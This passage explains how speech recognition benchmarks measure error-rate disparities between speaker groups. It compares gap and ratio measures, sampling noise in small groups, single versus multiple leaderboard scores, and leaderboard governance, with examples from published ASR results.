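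Danish users can recalculate the ranking for their own purposes, because the leaderboard publishes the score for every set. It also publishes each system's unedited transcripts, so researchers can test whether a different text normaliser changes the order.

### Gaps and ratios between groups

An average can improve while one group falls further behind. Researchers therefore also report the difference between the worst-served and best-served groups, in one of two ways:

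Gap = highest group error rate − lowest group error rate

Ratio = highest group error rate / lowest group error rate

Suppose a new version of a system lowers the WER from 20% to 5% for one group and from 30% to 10% for another. The gap has halved, from 10 points to 5, so a developer could truthfully announce that it is shrinking. But the ratio has risen from 1.5 to 2, so a critic could reply that the second group is now worse off relative to the first.

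The gap and the ratio between a system's highest and lowest WERs can also give different answers about which real system is more even. In the results Srivastav and colleagues list for five European languages, Cohere Transcribe ranges from 2.81% in Spanish to 5.60% in Portuguese, a gap of 2.8 points and a ratio of 2.0. One of Meta's Omnilingual systems ranges from 4.49% in Spanish to 7.63% in French, a gap of 3.1 points but a ratio of only 1.7. Cohere's system is more even by the gap and less even by the ratio, and it has the lower error rate in all five languages.

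The gap is closer to what users notice, because it gives the number of extra wrong words per hundred. The ratio helps show whether improvements reach all groups in proportion, but it becomes unstable when error rates are low. Ten errors in 2,000 words for one group and 20 in 2,000 for another give a ratio of 2, the same as error rates of 5% and 10%. The ratio also depends on whether researchers count wrong or correct words. In the example, the new version moves the ratio of correct words closer to 1, from 80/70 = 1.14 to 95/90 = 1.06, but moves the ratio of errors further away, from 30/20 = 1.5 to 10/5 = 2.

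Both measures can improve when a system gets worse. If the group with a 5% WER rose to 10%, matching the other group, the gap would fall to zero and the ratio to 1, but nobody would be better off. Builders should therefore publish each group's error rate alongside either measure.

Chance also inflates the gap and the worst-group score, especially when there are many small groups. The national benchmark has 12 conversation cells with 20 speakers each. With a spread of 15 points between speakers, the highest and lowest cells would differ by about 11 points on average even if all 12 had the same true error rate. For the four regions, with 260 speakers each, the difference would be about 2 points. Comparing the gaps of two benchmarks makes little sense if one divides its speakers into four groups and the other into twelve.

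### One score or several

Without a single score, the maker of System A could truthfully advertise the lowest WER in three of the five styles, and the maker of System B the lowest WER in conversation. If the benchmark's builders set the weights for a single score before they see any results, neither company can pick the column that suits it. A single score also makes it easy to follow progress over several years, provided that the test sets and weights stay the same.

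No single set of weights suits every buyer. Srivastav and colleagues report separate rankings for short English recordings, long English recordings and other European languages. In March, ElevenLabs Scribe v2 came seventh on the short recordings but first on the other two. The researchers also list speed separately. Parakeet v2 had a WER 0.63 points higher than Cohere's on the short recordings but processed them more than six times as fast, and speed could matter more than accuracy to a company with a large archive. Including speed in the score would require deciding how many extra errors to accept for each hour of computing time saved.

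A single score can also hide differences within one variety of a language. Bezzam and colleagues found that systems with nearly identical overall scores on Indian English differed substantially by the speaker's region. Weighting groups by usage does little to reveal such failures when the affected group is small. If a group produces 2% of the speech and its WER doubles from 20% to 40%, the weighted average rises by only 0.4 percentage points.

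Builders can guard against this by setting a maximum error rate for every large enough group and ranking only the systems that stay within it. With a limit of 25% for each speaking style, System A would fail with its 26% on interviews, however well it did on the other styles. Like the weights, the limit is a judgement. It should allow for sampling error so that a system does not fail because of a few unusual speakers.

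Someone also has to choose the domains, weights and limits. *Position: AI Leaderboards Are Underserving the Global South* (2026) argues that leaderboards lack independent governance, rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for changing their measures. It points out that good regional benchmarks already exist for India, Africa and Arabic, but that nothing obliges global leaderboards to include them. Maintainers sometimes include them voluntarily, as with the Indian sets on the Open ASR Leaderboard. With a published procedure, speakers of other varieties could ask for the same, and maintainers would have to give reasons for refusing.
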